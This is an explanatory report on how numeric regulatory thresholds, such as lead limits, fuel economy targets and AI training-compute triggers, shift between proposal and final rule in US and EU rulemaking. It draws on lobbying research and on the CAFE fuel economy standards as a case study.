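# How Numeric Safety Thresholds Change Between Proposal and Final Rule, and What That Means for AI

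## What is a numeric safety threshold, and when in rulemaking can it change?

A numeric safety threshold is a number in a rule that decides who the rule covers or what counts as compliance. Governments use these thresholds to regulate fuel economy, soot in city air, lead in workshops and the testing of driverless vehicles, and in the past few years they have begun to use them for artificial intelligence. People usually quote the final number. Officials, ministers, companies and White House staff may all have had a chance to change it before then, and judges and later governments may have a chance afterwards.

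Some thresholds limit conduct. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows at most 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of workplace air, averaged over eight hours, and an employer who exceeds that limit breaks the rule. Other thresholds are triggers, which determine who a rule covers. Crossing a trigger doesn't break the rule, but it brings duties that don't apply below it.

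Most AI thresholds are triggers. The European Union and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24.

Regulators sometimes propose duties before defining which firms they apply to. Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko (2019), in *On the formation of Dodd-Frank Act derivatives regulations*, studied 157 rules that the US derivatives regulator proposed after the financial crisis. The agency first proposed many rules on how firms must trade and report, and only later defined which firms and contracts those rules covered. Mankad and colleagues interpret this order as strategic, though an agency that was in a hurry and left the hardest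 definitions until last would have produced much the same order. Either way, companies had to comment on the duties before they knew whether they would be subject to them.

Regulators like numbers because a company can work out in advance whether it complies, an inspector can check with an instrument, and there is little left to argue about in court. A duty to act "reasonably" provides none of this certainty until someone litigates it. But a numeric threshold can treat nearly identical cases differently. Air with 51 micrograms of lead is barely worse than air with 49, yet a limit of 50 makes only the first illegal. Firms also adjust their behavior to stay below thresholds. An AI developer can stop a training run just short of one and avoid every duty it triggers, with almost the same model. Thresholds are also often based on a proxy for what lawmakers care about. Lawmakers count FLOP, for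 example, because what a model can do is much harder to measure.

### The parts of a threshold

The headline number is only one part of a numeric safety threshold. Slides by the Environmental Protection Network (2019), a US environmental policy group, divide an air quality standard into four parts: the indicator (which pollutant), the averaging time, the form (which statistic officials compare with the limit) and the level (the headline number). The protection people get depends on all four. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its limits on fine particles, it decided each part under a separate heading, as the contents list in the Federal Register (2006) shows. Exemptions also matter. Under the current air rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, officials may leave out readings from "exceptional events" such as wildfires.

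The same anatomy fits a compute trigger. The entries below are invented.

| Part | In a cap on factory emissions | In a trigger for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 10^25 |
| Unit | Tonnes of solvent | FLOP |
| Test method | A monitor in the chimney, or an estimate from purchases | Hardware logs, or an estimate from model size and data |
| Averaging or counting period | Each year, or each hour | All training, or only the last run |
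| Start date | When plants must comply | Models released after a set day |
| Exemptions | Start-up and repairs | Academic research |
| Penalty | A fine for each extra tonne | A share of the developer's revenue |

Suppose a draft rule caps a factory's solvent emissions at 100 tonnes a year. The factory emits 200 tonnes, so it must cut 100. Its owners then persuade the regulator not to count the 50 tonnes of vapour that escape during start-up and repairs. The final rule still has a cap of 100 tonnes, but only 150 tonnes of the factory's emissions now count, so it has to cut 50 tonnes, half as much as under the draft.

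A rule's effective stringency is how demanding it is in practice, given its test method, averaging, credits, exemptions, dates and penalties. Changing the penalties alone can lower it. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum civil penalty for missing US fuel economy standards to zero, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

Threshold drift is any change, in either direction, in a threshold's value or practical effect between its first draft and its application. The factory's cap drifted even though its value stayed the same. Policy drift is a change in a rule's effect because the world changed while the text did not. For example, a compute trigger might cover three developers in the year it becomes law and thirty a few years later, because chips have become cheaper. The two can overlap if the world changes during drafting, but they have to be researched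 differently. A researcher can hope to find out who asked for the start-up exemption, but nobody requested the change that cheaper chips caused.

### From first draft to final rule in the United States

Federal agencies make most binding rules through notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and responds to the significant ones in the final rule.

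Agencies usually develop the number before they publish a proposal, while staff write drafts, estimate costs and meet outsiders. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, a review of studies of rulemaking, estimated that this stage takes about twice as long as everything that follows, and called it the most important part of the process. Agency staff and their superiors can change the number freely during this period, and regulated firms, which Pierce found dominate the meetings, can press them to do so. Little of this is on the public record, though an agency may publish an advance notice asking for ideas, and it lists planned rules in a government-wide agenda, usually without a figure.

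The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, then reviews the draft, once before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final rule. Under *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, this review covers "significant" rules, including any likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency submits its text with an assessment of costs and benefits. OIRA normally has up to 90 days, with one extension of 30, and can return a draft with written reasons. If OIRA and the agency cannot agree, the president or vice president decides.

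In February 2025, President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies, commissions that had long issued rules without it. His order exempted only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, an October 2025 memo also promised to review deregulatory rules within 28 days, or within 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Loosening a threshold can therefore involve less scrutiny than tightening it.

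Changes made during OIRA review should be better documented than earlier ones, because Executive Order 12866 requires disclosure. After publication, the agency must identify the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft to OIRA and mark those OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency and keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders. The Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* page includes a link to the meetings on each draft under review. However, OIRA also reviews some drafts informally before the agency submits them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains. A number changed at that stage would already be in the submitted draft, so the agency would not have to list the change. Nobody can sue to enforce the order.

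An agency sets the first official number when it publishes a notice of its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the legal authority and either the terms of the proposal or the issues involved, and courts also expect the agency to disclose the studies it relied on. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a 2024 Transportation Department rule because the department had never let the public comment on a study essential to the rule.

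Anyone may comment, normally for at least 60 days under Clinton's order. Commenters cannot change the number themselves, but they can give the agency reasons to change it. Researchers have long tried to work out whose comments influence agencies. The 157 derivatives proposals drew about 30,000 letters, most of them about a handful of rules. The proposal, the letters and the agency's answers are all public, so a later reader can compare them.

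The agency's leaders then choose the final number, subject to a second OIRA review, and explain it in the rule's preamble. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Agencies sometimes issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comment. They may do this for "good cause", which judges have treated as close to an emergency clause. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31 percent of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no notice and comment. The Biden administration also issued appliance standards, including some for gas stoves, without advance notice, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them in August 2026. When an agency skips the proposal, readers have no earlier published number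 to compare with the threshold in the final rule.

### What judges check

People harmed by a rule can sue the agency. Judges can strike down a number or send it back to the agency, but they hardly ever write a new one. Two tests matter most in these cases.

One requirement is that the final rule be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. Agencies may change their minds after reading comments, but interested parties should have been able to anticipate the change. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) collects the main cases, including one on the lead limit.

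OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and adopted 50 in the final rule. Unions and industry groups challenged the standard, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 1980. The notice had asked whether 100 left an adequate margin of safety, whether to count harm that appears before symptoms do, and whether to allow for workers who are unusually sensitive to lead. The majority held that a careful reader would have anticipated a lower limit, though OSHA would have done better to list alternatives. The dissent called this "a plain absurdity" because the parties had filed thousands of pages and none of it was evidence about 50. The dissent's argument is strong, since opponents who contest everything else but don't address one number probably didn't expect it.

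Agencies have lost in court over much smaller edits. EPA once changed "substantial work will be required" to "substantial work is required" in a test for when truck makers could pay a penalty instead of meeting an emission standard, and the court found that it had given no warning of the change. In 2023 judges ruled against a pipeline safety regulator that had extended a valve requirement to gathering lines, which carry gas and oil from the wells. The analysis it had published beforehand dealt only with long-distance transmission lines, so the operators of gathering lines had not had a proper chance to comment.

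Pierce points out that because any big change after the proposal carries legal risk, agencies have a strong reason to settle the number before they publish it, in the stage that leaves the thinnest record. If the proposal and final rule have the same number, the comments may not have persuaded the agency to change it, or the bargaining may have ended before the proposal was published.

The other test is that a rule must not be "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be explained by its expertise. An agency setting a threshold must therefore tie the number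 to the rulemaking record. Judges ask only whether a number such as 50 falls in a reasonable range and whether the agency has explained how it chose the number, not whether it is exactly right.

Scholars disagree about how closely judges should review an agency's reasoning. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must be highly deferential once they reach this question. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, wants to keep the more demanding form of review, but concedes that the text of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act gives it little support and that the current Supreme Court could cut it back. If the Court did, a new administration could change a threshold with little explanation beyond having won the election.

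For now, repealing a rule takes the same steps as issuing one and must meet the same tests. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, add that an agency must explain any departure from its earlier findings and consider those who relied on the old rule. Courts have generally treated delaying a rule's start date as amending the rule, so an agency cannot postpone a published limit without notice and comment.

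Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly by passing a joint resolution that the president signs, under special procedures that the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) describes. The agency may not then reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law, but the statute does not define that phrase (Congressional Research Service, 2016). It is unclear whether an agency could reissue the same rule with a different number.

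### Legislatures and the European path

Neither test applies to a legislature. The Administrative Procedure Act excludes Congress from its definition of an agency, as Bowers and Sheffner note, and the definition does not cover state legislatures either. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency, so neither test applies to a number in an executive order. A legislative committee can change the compute threshold in a bill without justifying the change, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Researchers can compare versions of the bill, but they may find no official reason for the change.

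EU thresholds usually come from legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it, normally after a public consultation and an assessment of likely effects. Commission officials can change the number until the commissioners adopt the proposal, which is then published with its supporting documents. The Council and the Parliament then consider the proposal separately. In the Council, ministers from the member states agree on a common position, often after months of closed working-group meetings. In the Parliament, members propose amendments under their own names, and the chamber votes on a text. Both positions normally become public, so an outsider can compare the Commission's number with the Council's and the Parliament's.

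The last stage of EU lawmaking is harder to follow because negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues. They usually work from a table with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise, and they may agree on a number that none of the three started with. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Parliament could not routinely refuse access to the fourth column, but people still have to request it. The Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. EU judges can annul a law as disproportionate, but in areas of political choice they do so only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

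The number can still change after that. A law may let the Commission update technical details by delegated act, a follow-up measure that the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets a law, such as which computations to count, and these may put a developer near the threshold on the other side of it. Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means, but a dispute can take years to reach the court.

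## Whose comments change rules, and how can the cause be identified?

Most of the quantitative research is about the United States, where public rulemaking records make it possible. Researchers broadly agree that businesses write most of the detailed comments and that agencies often change rules after reading them. Showing that the comments caused the changes is much harder. An agency may have changed a limit because of a comment, because of a study it would have read anyway, or because it had always planned to.

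### What happens after people comment

Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-making Process*, compared the comments on about ten rules from three agencies with the final versions and did not find that businesses usually got their way. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found instead that business commenters influenced final rules, that other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose.

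The imbalance is greatest in technical rules that few outsiders follow. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, each covering one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. They counted the contacts in EPA's files, and law students read EPA's explanation of each final rule and coded every significant change as weakening or strengthening it. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments, about 35 per rule. Public interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes on about 13. Of those changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

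These figures are uncertain because EPA rarely named the commenter behind a change. Wagner and colleagues instead assumed that industry had asked for every weakening and public interest groups for every strengthening. Their coders also disagreed often. On changes that favored public interest groups, the agreement score was as low as 0.36, compared with their benchmark of 0.75. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, with a correlation of 0.56. But it also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, probably because the rules that drew many comments from one side drew many from the other. These correlations alone therefore can't show which comments caused the changes.

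The gap between the two sides is much smaller in rules that attract wide attention. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* coded agencies' answers on 708 issues in 12 prominent rules from seven agencies, each rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed with 41 percent of the comments that wanted a less stringent rule and 35 percent of those that wanted a more stringent one. They agreed with 54 percent of requests for clarification and only 14 percent of legal objections. These are success rates per request, so industry could still have gained more overall by making more requests.

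In Shapiro's sample, it made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue. The kinds of organizations that join together may matter more. Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organizations. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, analyzed 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

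### Lobbying before the proposal and at the White House

In the air pollution rules, most of the contact came before EPA proposed a rule. Wagner and colleagues counted an average of 178 contacts per rule at that stage. Industry had 84 informal contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, plus 86 written exchanges that began with EPA asking companies for information. State regulators had nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups had 0.7. Pierce cites a similar pattern for the Volcker rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks. Officials held about 450 meetings on it before the proposal, 93 percent of them with financial firms or their representatives.

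One ordinary reason agencies hold these meetings is that companies know how their plants work and officials often don't. But a company can also use that knowledge to draft the rule itself. Wagner and colleagues, drawing on earlier interviews, quote a corporate official who spent about nine months leading the preparation of a 300-page regulation, with technical data, and gave it to EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official said it "had a tremendous impact."

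Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, tried to measure the effect of private conversations at this stage. She followed 133 interested parties through 19 rules at seven transportation agencies, using government documents, a telephone survey of the participants and 15 interviews with officials. Off-the-record contacts were sometimes associated with changes in what the agency proposed, even after she accounted for formal comments and other public participation. She also found suggestive evidence that these contacts helped to stop some rules. All 19 rules began with an advance notice, which most rules do not have, so outsiders knew about them unusually early. Lobbying might matter more where only a few insiders know that a rule is coming.

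The best attempt to isolate the effect of lobbying looks at OIRA's review of final rules, the last step before publication. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outsiders lobbied OIRA on 126 of them. For those rules, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the agency's submitted draft with the published rule. The median change was 11 percent of the text, and each additional group that lobbied was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of change.

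This design is useful because, by the final review, the agency has already responded to the public comments and the White House has usually had earlier chances to ask for what it wants. Either one is less likely to be the cause of a change at this point. Haeder and Yackee also modeled why some rules attract lobbying, to correct for differences between those rules and the rest. They still cannot rule out that companies visit OIRA about rules that its economists already dislike.

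In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, the Social Security Administration drafted a rule that set a minimum number of cases for its judges to process each year. Members of the judges' union objected in public comments, the union then lobbied OIRA, and the final rule had no minimum. In another example, drug companies lobbied OIRA about a rule that would end the use of ozone-depleting substances in certain medicines. One group asked for more time for an asthma drug, and the final rule gave that drug an extra year. Haeder and Yackee call such cases suggestive, because nobody can observe what OIRA would have done without the lobbying.

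Their best-known result is that rules changed more when only industry lobbied. They found no such effect when only public interest groups did. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, took this as a sign that OIRA is biased against regulation. OIRA may treat the two sides differently, but this comparison cannot show it. Each industry-only meeting was associated with 2.3 more points of change. For meetings with only public interest groups, the estimate was higher, 5.0 points, but there were so few such cases that the true figure could easily be zero.

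The evidence is clearer that industry participates more. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), Haeder and Yackee counted nearly 800 meetings on 315 regulations, and industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of the attendance. They also reported that under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, OIRA asked for more and larger changes from agencies that experts rate as liberal, such as EPA.

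### Which provisions survive

Newer studies compare rules one provision at a time. For *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey wrote a program that extracts every sentence telling someone what they must, must not or may do. He used it to compare 954 proposed rules with their final versions, all published between 2016 and 2026. About 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. Roughly 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and the final rules contained about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. Leahey concludes that rulemaking filters proposed obligations more than it edits them.

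He notes that his program matches wording, not meaning. If an agency thoroughly rewrites an obligation, the program counts one removal and one addition, so some of the 6,700 new obligations are probably old ones in new words. The survival rate ranged from 57 percent at the Treasury to 19 percent at the Interior Department, and drafting habits could explain part of that gap.

Both of these text-based methods barely register a change in a single number. Replacing 40 with 50 in a rule of several dozen pages alters far less than 1 percent of the text, even if it is the most expensive edit in the document. A program that looks for similar sentences might well match the two versions and count the obligation as retained.

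Another approach is to check whose opinions a rule's text matches. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They used a language model to analyze more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The model matched each answer in the letters to the question the SEC had asked, which produced about 395,000 individual positions.

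Firms agreed with the SEC's proposed text 64 percent of the time, and retail investors (members of the public who own shares) agreed 39 percent of the time. On the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with a proposal. Among provisions that the SEC adopted, that gap shrank to 1.2 points. Among those it dropped, firms were 8.8 points less likely than average to have wanted them dropped, and retail investors were about 7 points more likely. The researchers suggest that rewriting a provision carries legal risk, so the SEC finds it easier to abandon one that meets strong opposition. On this reading, retail investors can sometimes stop a rule but seldom influence what it says.

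Firms therefore had their largest advantage before the comment period opened. Those that met with SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with the proposal, and 15 percent of firms' responses were accompanied by a meeting, compared with 1 percent of retail investors' responses. The meetings may have shaped the proposal, or the SEC and the firms it meets may tend to think alike. Downing and colleagues state that they measure agreement, not cause.

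### Three explanations for a revision

There are three main explanations for a number changing between the draft and final rule. The first is evidence, meaning officials learned something about the harm, the cost or what is technically possible. The second is comments, meaning officials responded to what people asked for, apart from any new facts they supplied. The third is bargaining, meaning someone who could block, delay or overturn the rule accepted it in return for a different number. A researcher would expect each to leave different traces.

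| | Evidence | Comments | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a new study, test or cost estimate, at any stage | Between the comment period and the final rule | Close to a meeting, vote, deadline or lawsuit |
| Direction | Either way, including against most commenters | Toward what the most numerous or most detailed letters asked for | Toward whoever could block the rule, often to a midpoint or round number |
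| Documents cited | Data from which a reader could work out the new number | Particular letters and the agency's answers to them | Few, or reasons that officials wrote after the change |
| Who gains | Whoever the facts favor | People who wrote in | People with the power to block, whether or not they wrote in |

In practice the three explanations overlap, mainly because comments often contain evidence. Suppose a manufacturer sends an agency a letter asking for a limit of 50 units, with test results showing that the best available filter cannot get below 45. The letter is a comment, the test results are evidence, and the agency knows the manufacturer can sue. If the agency changes the limit to 50, all three explanations fit.

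*Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) tracks how the research cited in EPA's economic analysis of a major proposal changed after the comment period. Comments from members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on which research EPA used, so evidence reached the agency partly through the most politically powerful commenters.

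Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded 300 comments on 30 financial rules and found that 80 percent contained only information. Threats to sue or go to Congress were rare, and richer organizations made them no more often than poorer ones. This is evidence against the idea that commenting is mostly open bargaining. But as Pierce explains, courts expect an agency to answer every well-supported criticism, so a careful technical letter creates legal risk even if it doesn't threaten a lawsuit. A letter's tone therefore doesn't show whether it influenced the agency through its information or through the legal risk it created.

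A citation is also weak evidence that a comment changed a rule. Downing and colleagues found that the SEC cited experts' letters far more often than the experts' success in changing rules would predict. The agency seems to have used those letters to justify decisions that went against them. A better sign that evidence changed a threshold is that the new number follows from the cited data and that officials had the data before they chose the number.

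Who gains from a change can be more revealing, especially when someone outside the process measures the gain. According to *Comments that Count*, a study of SEC rules on corporate governance, public companies mostly wrote letters that favored managers. When the SEC cited a company's letter in making a substantial change that favored managers, that company's share price tended to fall as the final rule was released. Investors apparently thought that managers had gained at their expense. The fall would be harder to explain if the letters had only corrected the SEC's mistakes about how companies work.

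When an agency moves a number after a company's request, it is responding to the evidence if it would have made the same change had its own staff produced the data. It is responding to the company if the same request without data would have been enough. Nobody can test either hypothetical on a past rule, but sometimes there is a rough substitute, such as a second regulator that had the same data and faced different companies.

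### Agencies that ask for more than they want

In a strategic proposal, an agency deliberately proposes a stricter or looser rule than it wants so that it has room to make concessions. Shapiro suggests that agencies may "over-propose" prominent rules so that they can look responsive when people object.

Suppose an agency wants to limit a pollutant to 50 units, where a lower number is stricter. It expects companies to fight whatever it publishes, so it proposes 40. The companies say that 40 would ruin them, and the agency settles at 50. The agency has the limit it wanted, but a newspaper reports that lobbyists weakened the limit by 10 units.

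The change in a threshold from proposal to final rule is the sum of padding and concession. Padding is the difference between the number the agency proposed and the one it wanted, and concession is the difference between the one it wanted and the one it adopted. The public record contains only the total.

| What happened | Agency's aim | Proposal | Final limit | Visible change | Real concession |
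|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies won | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| The agency padded its proposal | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Some of each | 45 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Companies won before the proposal | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

An outside observer could not tell the cases in the first three rows apart. The companies had the most influence in the last row, but a researcher who compared the proposal with the final rule would find no sign of it.

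It is unclear how common padding is. Wagner and colleagues doubt that it protected the public in the air pollution rules, for three reasons. Judges examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for meeting industry halfway overall. EPA could not predict how many objections would arrive, so it could not know how much to pad. Some of the final rules were also weaker than the law seemed to require, and environmental groups won five of the six cases that courts decided.

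The first two reasons apply better to a rule with 22 disputed issues than to a single headline number, where an agency can guess fairly well what companies will say. The third shows only that any padding was too small, not that there was none. The law on judicial review provides a stronger objection, because an agency that proposes 40 must publish reasons for 40, and its opponents can quote those reasons in court if it adopts 50. This makes padding risky, though less so if the agency also asks for comment on 50 in the proposal.

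To detect padding, a researcher needs some record of what the agency wanted before it published the proposal, such as an early staff draft, the version it first sent to OIRA, or an internal memo. The proposal may also contain a clue. If officials had already analyzed a limit of 50 in detail and found that it best balanced costs and benefits, they may have expected to adopt it.

### Choosing fights and counting changes

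The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect in practice. EPA logged many of its early conversations about the air pollution rules, but industry often got involved before a first draft existed, so even a complete log would not show what officials would have written on their own.

Interest groups also choose which rules to fight, and they are likely to choose the ones where they expect to win. Haeder and Yackee point out that a lobbying rate of 8 percent could mean that groups think OIRA lobbying is useless, or that they save it for the cases where it works. Suppose an agency is undecided about 10 of its 100 rules. Companies find out and lobby on those 10, and the agency changes eight of them. It also changes nine of the other 90. The agency would then have changed 80 percent of the lobbied rules and 10 percent of the rest, even if the lobbying had no effect. The same selection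 problem applies to public campaigns. *Public Pressure* describes how they draw attention to a small share of policies, which the organizing groups have picked.

Even a correct count of changes is a poor measure of their importance. If an agency accepted a dozen small requests for flexibility about paperwork and then halved the main limit, a count would show 12 changes that weakened the rule and one that strengthened it. Golden and other scholars have argued that most changes after a proposal are minor. Wagner and colleagues could not test this, because their method gave a new exemption for a whole industry the same weight as a small adjustment. They did find that fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only deadlines or paperwork.

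Comparing estimated costs gives a less one-sided picture of how rules change. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors less regulation, compared estimates at the proposed and final stages for 160 rules from 2012 and 2013. Estimated costs did not consistently fall: they rose for 46 percent of the rules, fell for 28 percent and stayed the same for 25 percent. But an agency can also raise its estimate because it has better data, even if the rule itself stays the same.

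### Questions to ask about each case

A researcher can read the documents for a single threshold in order, which is not possible in a large study of hundreds of rules. The questions below apply to each case that follows.

1. What was the first number, who wrote it, and is there any draft older than the published proposal?
2. When exactly did the number change, and what had happened just before?
3. What did officials cite for the new number, did they have it before they made the change, and does the number follow from it?
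4. Who asked for the new number, who asked for a different one, and who could have blocked the rule?
5. Who gained from the change, and did they say so at the time?
6. Did the test method, exemptions, dates or penalties change too, so that the rule became stricter or looser than the number suggests?
7. Is there any sign that officials wanted the final number all along?
8. Did another regulator with the same evidence, but different companies or politics, choose a different number?

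## Why have American fuel economy targets moved in both directions?

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program in 1975, after an oil shock, to reduce American dependence on Middle Eastern oil, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, sets the standards. CAFE is an energy rule with disputed safety effects, but it is worth studying because its numbers are unusually well documented. Since 2010, NHTSA has taken five sets of standards from a first public figure to a final rule, all in miles per gallon (mpg).

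The safety dispute is about the side effects of fuel economy standards. In its latest proposal, NHTSA (2025) argued that the strict standards of the program's early years led carmakers to build smaller, lighter cars, which put their occupants at greater risk in a crash. It also modeled how people may keep older cars longer if new ones cost more, and drive more if each mile costs less. The US Department of Transportation's press release for the final rule, *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, credits looser standards with saving 1,900 lives by encouraging new car sales. That is true only if looser standards make cars cheaper and lower prices increase sales. *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (St. John, 2026) reports that experts doubt either will necessarily happen.

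### How a fleet average works

NHTSA publishes curves that give every vehicle a target based on its footprint, roughly the area between its four wheels, rather than setting a minimum for each model. Bigger vehicles get lower targets, partly to remove the incentive to shrink cars. Cars and light trucks have separate curves. After each model year, the agency averages the targets of the vehicles a company built and compares the result with their laboratory test results.

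Both figures are harmonic averages, which reflect the fuel the fleet would burn if every vehicle drove the same distance. If a company builds n₁ vehicles with a target of T₁, n₂ with a target of T₂ and so on, its standard is:

(n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/T₁ + n₂/T₂ + …)

A company that builds equal numbers of vehicles with targets of 50 and 30 mpg must therefore average 37.5 mpg, not 40.

The mpg figure in the news is NHTSA's forecast of what the curves will require, given the vehicles it expects people to buy. In an earlier round, NHTSA (2022) gave a figure of "roughly 49" mpg because many readers think about the standards that way. The requirement falls if buyers choose bigger vehicles, even if the rule stays the same. If the standard were 50 mpg for cars and 35 for trucks, a fleet that is half trucks would have to average 41.2 mpg, and a fleet that is two-thirds trucks would have to average 38.9.

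The real fleet has also shifted toward light trucks, which grew from 19.3 percent of the market in 1975 to 64.7 percent in model year 2024, according to NHTSA figures quoted in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments To National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026). NHTSA partly blames its own rules, because carmakers almost stopped making station wagons and turned to minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks and face looser standards. The Alliance, the carmakers' trade group, attributes the shift to customers who want more seats, towing capacity and cargo space. Both explanations are plausible, since looser truck standards make it cheaper to supply what those customers want.

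Credits and penalties also affect how demanding the program is. A company that beats its standard earns credits, which it has been able to sell to companies that fall short. The official calculation gives electric vehicles very high mpg values, so companies that make only electric cars have had many credits to sell. A company that misses its standard and has too few credits owes a civil penalty.

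### One legal test, many answers

By law, each standard must be the "maximum feasible" for its model year. NHTSA weighs four factors: technological feasibility, economic practicability, the effect of other federal vehicle standards on fuel economy, and the country's need to conserve energy. Congress did not specify how to weight them, but it barred the agency from considering the fuel economy of battery-electric cars, the electric driving of plug-in hybrids, or the availability of credits.

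NHTSA has used this test to justify very different numbers for the same vehicles. In 2020 it concluded that 1.5 percent a year was the maximum feasible increase through model year 2026. Two years later, under a new president, it chose 8 percent a year for 2024 and 2025 and 10 percent for 2026. Car technology had not changed that much in two years, so most of the difference must have come from how officials weighed costs against energy savings. The 2025 proposal includes a section on why its conclusion differs from those of NHTSA's 2020, 2022 and 2024 rules.

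The law also makes it easier to lower a standard than to raise one, because carmakers must get advance notice of an increase but not of a reduction. When President Biden ordered a review of the standards for 2021 to 2026, NHTSA found that it could not raise any before model year 2024. The reductions NHTSA issued in 2026 reach back to model year 2022, whose vehicles had already been on the road for years.

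The first big reversal came in the 1980s. By most accounts, General Motors and Ford asked for a lower standard because cheaper gasoline had revived demand for large cars. NHTSA cut the standard for cars from 27.5 mpg to 26 for model year 1986 and restored it in 1990. Chrysler opposed the cut because it had already spent money to comply.

### Proposals and final rules

The table compares the first public number with the final one in each round since 2010. An asterisk marks a widely reported figure that does not come from a document or news report named in this section.

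| Round | First number | Final number | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 47 to 62 mpg in 2025,* then 54.5 in the 2011 deal* | 54.5 mpg in 2025 on one measure,* 48.7 to 49.7 on another* | Within the first range |
| 2018–2020 | No increase after 2020* | 1.5% a year, reaching 40.4 mpg in 2026 | Stricter |
| 2021–2022 | 8% a year for 2024 to 2026* | 8%, 8% and 10%, reaching about 49 mpg in 2026 | Stricter |
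| 2023–2024 | 2% a year for cars and 4% for light trucks, reaching 58 mpg in 2032 | 2% a year for cars, and for light trucks only from 2029, reaching 50.4 mpg in 2031 | Looser |
| 2025–2026 | 0.25% to 0.5% a year, reaching 34.5 mpg in 2031 | Up to 1% a year, reaching 34.9 mpg in 2031 | Slightly stricter |

The 2020 figures come from DieselNet's *USA*, a summary of vehicle standards. The 2023 proposal appears in a briefing by MEMA (2023), a trade group for parts suppliers, that quotes NHTSA's website.

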